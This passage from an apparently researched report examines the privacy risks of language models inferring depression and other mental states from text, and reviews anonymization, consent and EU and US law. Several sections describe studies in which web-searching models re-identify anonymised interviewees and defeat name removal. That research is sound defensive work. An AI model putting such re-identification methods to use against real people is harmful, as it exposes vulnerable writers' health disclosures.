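None of these studies measured the risk to an ordinary survey respondent. The Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, and Lermen and colleagues expect such people to be easier to identify than most. The scientists had published papers about the projects they described.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched for the people behind all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews. Models named a person for 73 of them, but gave the same name in at least three of four runs for only 43 (3.4% of the total). Matches were more common among scientists than among the general workforce. Even these 43 are uncertain, because there was no list of true names to check them against and a model can repeat the same mistake.

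Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so that they would know whom each interview described. The five best combinations of model and settings correctly identified 47% to 48% of these people. Averaged across all combinations, models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. The researchers suggest that a professor's institution, field and publications together point to one person, while actors share their credits with large casts. The actors' interviews also contained relatively few personal details. Wen and Li warn against treating any of these figures as the risk for the general population.

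People who have published little about themselves should be harder to find through a web search, but how much harder is unknown. The studies also didn't test whether a relative, employer or former partner could recognize someone's story, perhaps without searching the web.

Short answers are much less likely to identify the person who wrote them. Thousands of people could have written "lonely, tired, sad, empty, worried". In Gu and colleagues' study, five words chosen from a list matched the PHQ-9 at least as well as a whole paragraph did, so researchers who need only a score can avoid collecting life stories.

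### Inferring what people never stated

Models can also infer sensitive facts from data that people share for other reasons. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had 465 people in the United States install an app that used their contacts, calendar, location and ten photos. Popular social media apps ask for similar access. Two open models then made guesses about each person, and the app showed each participant five of these guesses, about 2,300 in total.

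Of these guesses, 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6%, or about 60, concerned mental health. Some needed little inference, as when the model concluded that someone had ADHD from a calendar entry celebrating two months on Concerta. Others were more speculative. From a screenshot of a post about complex post-traumatic stress disorder, a model guessed that the user or someone close to them had experienced trauma.

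The participants rated how accurate the guesses were:

| Rating | Share of guesses |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Nearly a third of the models' guesses (30.9%) were wrong to some degree. This figure covers all topics, including income and religion, so the error rate for mental health may differ. Vague wording probably raised the models' accuracy, because about a quarter of the guesses were about "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right than a claim about one person.

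Radway and colleagues call their system's accuracy a lower bound, because a large company would have more data and computing power. But the system picked out the guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. A company that kept every guess could have a higher error rate.

A third of the errors that participants described were wrong assumptions about income, often based on the neighbourhood. The model got the time wrong in 19% of the errors and the person wrong in 12%. Models also make these two mistakes with text about distress. Some guesses were about people who had never installed the app. Family members or relationships came up in 9.6% of guesses, and children in 2.2%.

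People are poor at predicting what a model could infer about them. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 people in the United States to judge which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent these inferences, their rewrites were only partly effective and worked less well than ChatGPT's. Posting nothing doesn't fully protect people either. UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) describes research in which AI inferred the politics, education and employment status of 891 Australians from the Facebook ads they had seen.

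### Why a wrong inference is also a privacy harm

People may act on a guess about someone's mental state even when it is wrong. For example, an employer who believes an applicant is depressed may reject them. The applicant may never learn of the guess, and one who does might have to disclose medical records to disprove it, losing more privacy.

In Radway and colleagues' study, participants were comfortable with 66% of a model's accurate guesses about them but only 27% of its extremely inaccurate ones. One participant, whose income the model had overestimated, worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe the estimate. Others liked errors that flattered them, so discomfort depends partly on what the error is.

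A wrong identification can do more damage, because it attaches someone else's whole story to a stranger. If somebody tried to name the people whose texts are in a depression dataset and 90% of the names were right, a list of 100 would include ten people who had written none of the texts. Each could be linked to another person's suicidal thoughts or childhood abuse. Some of Wen and Li's models had the right name in their search results but gave a different answer, and in 82% of these cases they named the wrong person.

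### Running the model locally, or relying on a contract

Researchers who run an open model on their own computers don't have to send the text to another company. But doing so doesn't make the writers harder to identify if the text leaks, or limit what the model infers.

How much accuracy is lost by using a downloadable model depends on the model and the task. *Text Psychometrics* notes that these models tend to perform worse than the leading commercial ones and need powerful hardware, although compressed versions can run on a personal computer. In Zhu and colleagues' interviews about stressful experiences, two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, gave the right answer about depression for 80% and 78% of people, while three commercial models scored 77% to 86%. For anxiety, the open models scored 65% and 62%, and the commercial ones 49% to 72%. The best commercial score was six or seven points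 above the better open one. But always answering "no" would have done about as well as the best model on both conditions, so this gap is weak evidence about which model recognizes illness better.

Ling and Chorney (2026), in *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, tested open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The best accuracy was 67.7%, and they conclude that current local models are not good enough for screening. Their results support that conclusion for small models with one standard prompt. They didn't test a commercial model on the same interviews, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a local model instead.

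Fine-tuning can close the gap between small local models and commercial ones. In Fodor and colleagues' study of drug-trial interviews, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which is small enough to run locally, had a lower average error than GPT-4.1. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small fine-tuned model that fits on a consumer graphics card matched a leading commercial model on radiology reports. But fine-tuning needs labelled examples, which a small research team may not have.

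A contract that forbids the provider from keeping the texts or training on them doesn't reduce accuracy, because the researchers can use the same model on the same words. But the provider still receives the texts, and the people who wrote them can't check that it has deleted every copy. *Can AI interview?* (2026), whose researchers built their own system for local models, adds that the assurances EU data protection law requires are hard to get from large commercial providers.

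### Removing or rewriting identifying details

Rewriting a text can protect its writer even after the text becomes public, unlike local models and contracts. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of Anthropic's interviews that they had matched to a person or a small group, and applied several anonymization methods to each. Three language models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again. To measure how much useful information survived, the researchers used 4,758 pairs, each combining a fact about an interviewee's background with something that person had said, and counted how often another model could still recover both.

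| Method | Interviews identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names, places and similar items | 26–40 | 96% |
| Rewriting with a short prompt | 11–18 | 87% |
| Rewriting with a detailed prompt | 23–33 | 97% |
| Earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, with an open model | 2–7 | 76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59% |

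The ranges run from the least to the most successful of the three models. AURA, the researchers' own method, first looks for details that could identify the interviewee and then rewrites only those passages. It used an open model that can run locally, so the original text need not go to a company. AURA clearly did better than the earlier method on both measures, but it still lost about a quarter of the information, and a stronger search model might identify more people.

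The random replacements in the last two rows use differential privacy, which guarantees mathematically that, for any two original words, the probability of choosing a given replacement differs by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. The strongest setting, ε = 10, allows a factor of about 22,000. This guarantee is very loose, yet the replacements had already made the text useless for analysis.

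Wen and Li also tested name removal on 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one model had originally identified the person. After the software removed the names, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of these interviews. Replacing identifying details with false ones lowered the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still found the right person.

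False details can also spoil the text for mental health research. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that faulty de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. In Lim and Kim's example, rewriting turns delusions of persecution into delusions of grandeur. Their system therefore changes a patient's age and circumstances only within limits set by the diagnosis, and keeps the order of events. On 90 published case histories, it produced less identifiable texts than ordinary rewriting with the same model and preserved the diagnoses. They judged identifiability by expert ratings, similarity to the original and GPT-5's assessments. These measures may not reflect the risk that someone could identify a patient through a web search.

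None of these studies measured how anonymization changes a PHQ-9 estimate. Changing "nurse" to "health worker" should hardly matter, but changing "since my twin died" to "since a family event" removes evidence of grief. Researchers can measure the effect by scoring a sample of texts before and after anonymization and checking whether the estimates correlate less with the questionnaire scores.

### Restricting access, or publishing only scores

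Researchers can also keep the texts off the internet and let only approved colleagues analyse them, preferably on a secure computer from which nobody can copy the data. This makes large-scale searches by strangers much harder, although an approved user could still recognize somebody. The analysis loses no accuracy because the words stay the same.

The main drawback of withholding data is that fewer people can check the results. Confidentiality agreements and regulations prevent Fodor and colleagues from releasing their trial interviews or trained models. Tieleman and colleagues, who estimated depression from conversations with the chatbot Ash, withhold the conversations and questionnaire answers. Other researchers can request summary statistics, but the company that makes Ash reviews each request. By contrast, Watawana and colleagues had access to other teams' transcripts, which allowed them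 to show that models detect depression partly from the interviewer's words.

Publishing each person's scores without the text removes the life story and lets others repeat the statistical analysis. But they can't rescore the answers with a better model or check whether the first model scored song lyrics as despair. Scores can also identify people if the file includes too many other personal details. Wen and Li cite a classic estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. If the file included all three, anyone who knew them about a neighbour could look up the neighbour's depression score. Giving age in ten-year bands and region instead of postcode greatly reduces this risk, but prevents other researchers from studying small areas or exact ages.

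## What did the writers agree to, and what does the law allow?

People who agree to write about their mood have not necessarily agreed to every later use of the text. Consent is clearest in a new study, where researchers can tell participants that a language model will estimate the severity of depression from each answer, and participants can then decline or leave things out. Even this consent has limits, because people are poor at predicting what a model can infer from their words. Someone who agrees to "computer analysis of your answer" may not expect it to produce a score for suicidal thoughts that they chose not to mention.

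Consent is weaker when researchers use a new model to analyze old answers, and weakest when someone scores public posts by people who never joined a study.

### Old answers, new model

In August 2020, Gu and colleagues, a team with members at Lund University in Sweden, collected paragraphs about depression through the recruitment platform Prolific. About half of the people recruited had reported a diagnosis of major depression or generalized anxiety disorder. Ganesan and colleagues, who later reused the paragraphs, report that Gu's team told participants they did not have to take part or finish, and promised them anonymity. They also report that all the participants consented to take part and to share their anonymised data openly. Sweden's ethics authority decided that the study did not need ethical approval.

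Ganesan and colleagues then sent 955 of the paragraphs to GPT-4, and later to GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so nobody could have described it to the participants in 2020.

There is a fairly strong case that the consent covers this. The participants knew the study was about depression, and they filled in the PHQ-9 themselves after writing. GPT-4 estimated the same nine symptoms they had already reported on, for research on the same subject. They had also agreed to open sharing, which lets strangers analyse the data in ways nobody has planned. If every new method required new consent, researchers would have to trace people whose identities they had promised not to keep.

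The objection is that people can consent only to what they can roughly foresee. In 2020, a participant could easily picture a psychologist reading the answers or a program counting words, but probably not a company's model inferring symptoms the participant had not mentioned. The promise of anonymity has also become harder to keep, because language models can now cheaply identify some writers from details in their texts. And the right to withdraw does little to protect participants once strangers have downloaded copies of the data, especially if nobody can tell which answer belongs to whom.

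The consent seems to cover rescoring the answers for depression, provided the texts contain nothing that could identify the writers. It is a poor basis for inferring something unrelated, such as a personality disorder, and it doesn't cover trying to identify the writers. Sending the texts to OpenAI adds little risk if they are already public, because the company could download them anyway. The added risk would be much greater for a dataset that only approved researchers may use.

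The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, but it does apply if somebody could identify the writer by means that they are reasonably likely to use. As those means become cheaper, a dataset that was anonymous in 2020 may become personal data even if nobody changes it. According to a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, can still be personal data in some circumstances.

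When researchers do hold personal data, the GDPR generally treats further scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. It makes no such allowance for commercial reuse. In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had set up to sell customer-service software. The charity pointed out that users had accepted terms of service that disclosed data sharing. Critics doubted that anyone texting in a crisis reads such terms, and the charity ended the arrangement within days.

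### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter users who worried about their friends. The app searched the tweets of every account a subscriber followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond. It did not tell the people whose tweets it searched or ask their permission.

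Critics objected within hours. An alert could go to a bully or a stalker as easily as to a friend, and it might arrive when the writer was most vulnerable. Some people with mental health problems said they would have to stop tweeting openly about how they felt. Samaritans answered that the tweets were already public and argued that, legally, it was neither the controller nor the processor of the data. It suspended the app after nine days, then closed it for good and deleted the data in March 2015. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, took the view that the app risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the Data Protection Act.

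The charity should have asked the writers for consent to the search, but it asked only the subscribers, who agreed to receive alerts. People who tweet to a few hundred followers don't normally expect software to read every tweet and report signs of suicide risk to whoever asks, even though the tweets are public and a friend might notice any one of them. The app may have helped some people, but it closed before anyone could find out.

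Surveys suggest that many social media users expect researchers to ask before using their posts. Fiesler and Proferes (2018) asked 268 Twitter users about research on public tweets. Most had not known that researchers used them, and most thought that researchers should ask first. They were less bothered by having their tweets analyzed among millions than by being quoted with their username. In a British survey of 564 social media users by Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017), about four in five expected researchers to ask before publishing their posts, and nine in ten wanted to remain anonymous. In focus groups about detecting depression on Twitter (Mikal, Hurst and Conway, 2016), participants were generally comfortable with anonymous estimates for whole populations but much less comfortable with singling out individuals.

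All three studies used volunteers and predate today's language models, so the percentages may have changed. But they point to a practical distinction for researchers between estimating the share of a city's posts that express low mood, which requires no score for any named person, and picking out individuals, as Samaritans Radar was designed to do.

### What a consent form should now tell people

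Many forms still describe "analysis of your answers" and "sharing of anonymised data". For a study in which a model will infer mental states, people need to know more:

- what the model will estimate, with examples, and that it may estimate symptoms they do not mention
- whether the text will go to an outside company, which one, how long it may keep the text, and whether it may train models on it
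- who will see an individual's score, and that the score may be wrong
- whether anybody will read the answers in time to respond to a mention of suicide, and where to get help if not
- that removing names does not guarantee anonymity, so they should leave out details that others might recognize
- whether the researchers will publish the full text, share it with approved teams only, or publish scores alone
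- which later uses they are agreeing to, and which the researchers rule out, such as advertising, insurance or attempts to identify them
- the last date on which they can withdraw, and what the researchers can no longer delete after that date

Consent forms should have separate boxes for taking part, sharing the text and later reuse, so that someone can join a study without releasing a paragraph about their divorce. Researchers can't list every future model on a form, but they can ask for consent to a type of use, such as "research on depression by teams that an ethics committee has approved", and keep a web page that lists each new use. If they also store contact addresses separately from the answers, they can offer people a chance to object, but the addresses make the data easier to link to a person than data from a fully anonymous survey.

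### When an inference counts as health data in the EU

Any use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. Article 9 also prohibits the use of special category data, which include data about health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status.

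A PHQ-9 form with a name on it plainly fits that definition. The Court of Justice has gone much further in a series of rulings, extending protection to information that nobody stated outright. In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court held that this was processing of data about sexual orientation, because readers could deduce an official's orientation from the partner's name.

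In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court held that the details of customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though it was only probable that the medicines were for the customers themselves.

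None of these cases involved a language model that scores text, but their reasoning applies closely to one. If a model labels a named respondent "probably moderately depressed", the label reveals, with some probability, something about that person's mental health. It would therefore count as health data even if the label is wrong or the respondent never mentioned health.

The limits of this rule are unsettled. A careful reader could guess at the writer's mental state from almost any long email, so a literal reading of the Court's test would make most writing health data. One sensible limit would be to treat ordinary text as health data only when it mentions health or when somebody uses it to estimate health, but that fits poorly with the Court's statement that the company's aim is irrelevant. Article 9 almost certainly covers a PHQ-9 estimate for someone who wrote a product review, but probably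 not a rating of how cheerful the review sounds.

Four of the exceptions matter most for this kind of work:

| Exception in Article 9 | Likely effect on inferred mental states |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Works if people know what the model will infer and can refuse freely |
| Data the person has "manifestly made public" | May cover a public post that states a diagnosis, but probably not a diagnosis that a model infers from other posts |
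| Scientific research, on the basis of EU or national law | Needs safeguards, and some countries also require ethical approval |
| Health care under professional secrecy | Covers clinics and occupational doctors, not an ordinary manager or advertiser |

The Court reads the second exception narrowly. In the Meta case, it required the user to have clearly chosen to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. In a later case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems (C-446/21, 2024), it held that his mentioning his sexual orientation in a public discussion did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. By the same logic, posting "I have depression" once does not make public the weekly severity score that a model could calculate from everything else the person writes.

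### Why the AI Act's ban leaves out text

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, but only if they use biometric data. Such data result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's guidelines confirm that inferring emotions from written text falls outside the ban, so it does not cover a model that checks written staff comments for distress.

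An employer therefore breaks the ban by using software to judge from the sound of a call whether an employee is sad, unless an exception applies. The ban doesn't cover software that reads only a transcript of the same call, because it uses text. The exception for medical and safety purposes is narrow, and under the guidelines it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. The ban also protects job applicants. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear whether the ban covers longer-lasting moods as well as emotions.

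The ban was introduced because emotion recognition is unreliable and because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. Both reasons also apply to text. A language model may confuse tiredness from chemotherapy with depression, and an employee can't easily refuse a staff survey. But the ban depends on the type of data, not on how much harm the inference could do.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is legal but high-risk, and carries extra duties. Text-based systems can also be high-risk for other reasons, for example if an employer uses them to evaluate staff. In June 2026, Parliament approved a package that, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), simplifies compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package has been in force since July, with later deadlines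 for some duties.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

That package is one half of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The other half would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. EU governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as simplification. They can't negotiate a final text until Parliament has a position too. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament's position in February 2027. It may come later, because Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest political group has paused Parliament's negotiations.

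Before publishing its proposal to amend the GDPR, the European Commission dropped the change that would have most affected inferred mental states. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* describes a leaked draft that would have protected only data that "directly revealed" someone's health, which would have undone the *Lindenapotheke* rule. A model's guess about someone's health from a hundred tweets about football might then have lost the protection that a tweet about a diagnosis would have kept. *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of EU data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" that the Commission had dropped the idea.

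Three other proposals matter for text about mental health:

| | Commission, November 2025 | Governments, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person | Keep the present definition |
| Developing and running AI with personal data | "Legitimate interest" can be the legal basis | Same, with a reference to the existing right to object |
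| Sensitive data in AI | New exception to Article 9 for AI development and operation | Allow use in AI training, with safeguards |

The first change would have helped anyone who receives text without names. A company scoring "anonymous" survey answers could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if the employer that sent the answers could recognize every writer. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments had opposed the change since February.

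The second row is the most disputed. noyb, the campaign group founded by Schrems, argues in *AI* that AI companies could use decades of old chats and social media posts without asking anyone. By contrast, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in June, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, that governments were cutting back the reform and leaving more to regulators who already interpret the GDPR too strictly. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that EU data protection authorities consider a new rule unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest.

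For depression scores, noyb's warning is somewhat overstated, because a legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6. A company that infers health data still needs an exception under Article 9. The slides describe the proposed exception as one for "incidental or residual" sensitive data, such as a diagnosis that appears by chance in a huge training set. A company that sets out to estimate users' depression is not handling such data incidentally. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a draft from May would not have applied the exception to data from users' prompts. Without that limit, a chatbot company could more easily keep users' messages about despair in its training data. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the governments' early retreats but still called for the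 rules on sensitive data in AI to be dropped or tightened.

### Why US health privacy law misses most apps

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information depends on who holds it, although many Americans assume that all of it is protected. The law applies to health plans, to most doctors, clinics and hospitals, and to companies that handle data for them. It covers a patient's answers to questions about depression in an app that a clinic runs, but normally not the answers the same person gives in a similar app downloaded from a store. Social networks, general chatbots and universities that recruit survey participants online are usually not covered either.

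The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of this gap, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In 2023, it took action against BetterHelp, which sells online counselling. The company had promised to keep users' data private, but gave their email addresses, IP addresses and intake questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million, and the FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising.

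Some of the data BetterHelp shared was just a list of email addresses, but it was sensitive because everybody on the list had sought therapy. This is the same kind of deduction as in the Lithuanian case. But the FTC's case relied heavily on the company's broken promises, so a company that states in its terms that it will infer users' moods is harder to challenge this way. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and what they do with users' conversations. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

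Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, covers mental health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by algorithm or machine learning. The act treats inferring this information as collecting it, so a company needs consent to estimate a Washington resident's depression from their shopping or messages, unless the estimate is necessary for a service the person has asked for. The company needs separate consent to share the result and a signed authorisation to sell it, and residents can sue over violations. The act doesn't protect people in their role as employees, and it exempts much formally supervised research. It also excludes some publicly available information, so its effect on scores that companies derive from public posts is less certain.

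States have also begun to regulate chatbots and AI in therapy. The laws differ in what they ask of a system that infers mental states:

- California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they made such referrals, without identifying users.
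- New York has required AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services since November 2025.
- Utah's 2025 law restricts companies that offer mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type.
- Illinois, also in 2025, barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states in therapy.

California and New York require chatbot companies to look for a mental state that Illinois forbids therapists to detect with software. The settings differ because a therapist is there to notice a client's distress, while a chatbot user may be alone. A therapist in Illinois who used a model to estimate depression from session transcripts would probably break the law, even if the client agreed and the model was accurate.

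### An employer scores staff comments for burnout

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees asks in its yearly survey, "How has work been lately?" It gives the comments to a language model, which rates each one for burnout from 0 to 10. Companies already analyse staff messages in a similar way. In February 2024, CNBC reported that Aware, a software company whose clients included Walmart, Delta and Starbucks, used AI to monitor the sentiment of employees' messages on services such as Slack. Aware said its analytics tool did not show individual names, though a separate tool could reveal them in certain cases.

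In the EU, the AI Act's ban would not stop the survey, because the comments are text. The GDPR probably would stop it if the company could link scores to people. The World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, so the employer might argue that the score isn't health data. That argument looks weak after *Lindenapotheke*, because a high burnout score suggests something about the person's mental health.

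The employer would then need an exception under Article 9. Consent is a poor basis because employees may fear the consequences of refusing, and regulators rarely consider such consent freely given. An occupational health service bound by professional secrecy has a better claim to see individual scores than a manager does. In a related case in 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded customer-service calls, although it did not treat the data as special category. It stressed that employees are in a vulnerable position. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same reasoning in the AI Act's later ban.

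Reporting only group results is safer, but the groups must be large and must not overlap in ways that expose smaller groups. Suppose the company reports that 10 of 40 people in a department have high scores, and a second chart shows 8 of 36 for the department without its night shift. Anyone can subtract and learn that two of the four people on the night shift have high scores. A manager who knows how they write may also recognize their comments. The company could have an outside firm hold the text and return only themes and averages for groups above a minimum size.

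Employees can also ask for a copy of the data an employer holds on them, and may discover a burnout score that way. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights. However, the May draft kept the full duty to inform people in employment, according to Agence Europe.

In the United States, neither HIPAA nor Washington's act would normally apply to the survey. The most relevant limit is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which allows medical examinations of employees only if they are job-related and necessary for the business, or part of a voluntary health programme. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a psychological test for employees seeking promotion was a medical examination, partly because it was designed to reveal mental illness. An employer that scored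 named comments for depression would risk the same ruling. A vague "engagement" score would carry less risk, even if it correlated with depression.

### A chatbot company scores conversations for suicide risk

In 2017, Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. Reviewers could then send information about support to the user or contact emergency services. Facebook did not use the software in the EU, where the GDPR was about to apply. More recently, OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature and the audit of the chatbot Ash, both described earlier, have relied on automated detection in private conversations.

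A user who writes about suicidal thoughts has already revealed health data. Under the GDPR, the company needs an exception to process that data or to store a risk score. The exception for "vital interests" applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. A company might argue this for somebody in the middle of an overdose, but it can't plausibly do so for every user it scans, since OpenAI estimates that only about 0.15% of users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Explicit consent is the most obvious alternative, though the users most at risk may be the ones who refuse. National or EU law could also authorise scanning in the public interest, with safeguards.

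A company's response to a worrying message matters as much as detecting it. The least intrusive system recognizes the message, shows a crisis line in its reply and stores no score. This would meet much of what California and New York require, and in Washington a company could argue that it is part of providing a safe chatbot. Each further step needs its own justification. If a score stays on the account for months, a hacker, a court or a future owner of the company can obtain it, and the user may never know that it exists. Alerting a relative also discloses the inference to somebody else, so the company can justify the alert more easily if it asked the user to choose a contact in advance.

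Using the scores for another purpose is the hardest to defend. If a company told users that it checked conversations only for safety and then used the results to sell antidepressants or therapy, it would repeat what the FTC accused BetterHelp of doing. It would need consent for the new purpose in Washington State, and explicit consent in the EU. Training a better risk detector is less clear-cut, because users might benefit. But someone who accepts a crisis message has not agreed to let engineers study the conversation, so the company should ask for that separately, at a calmer time.
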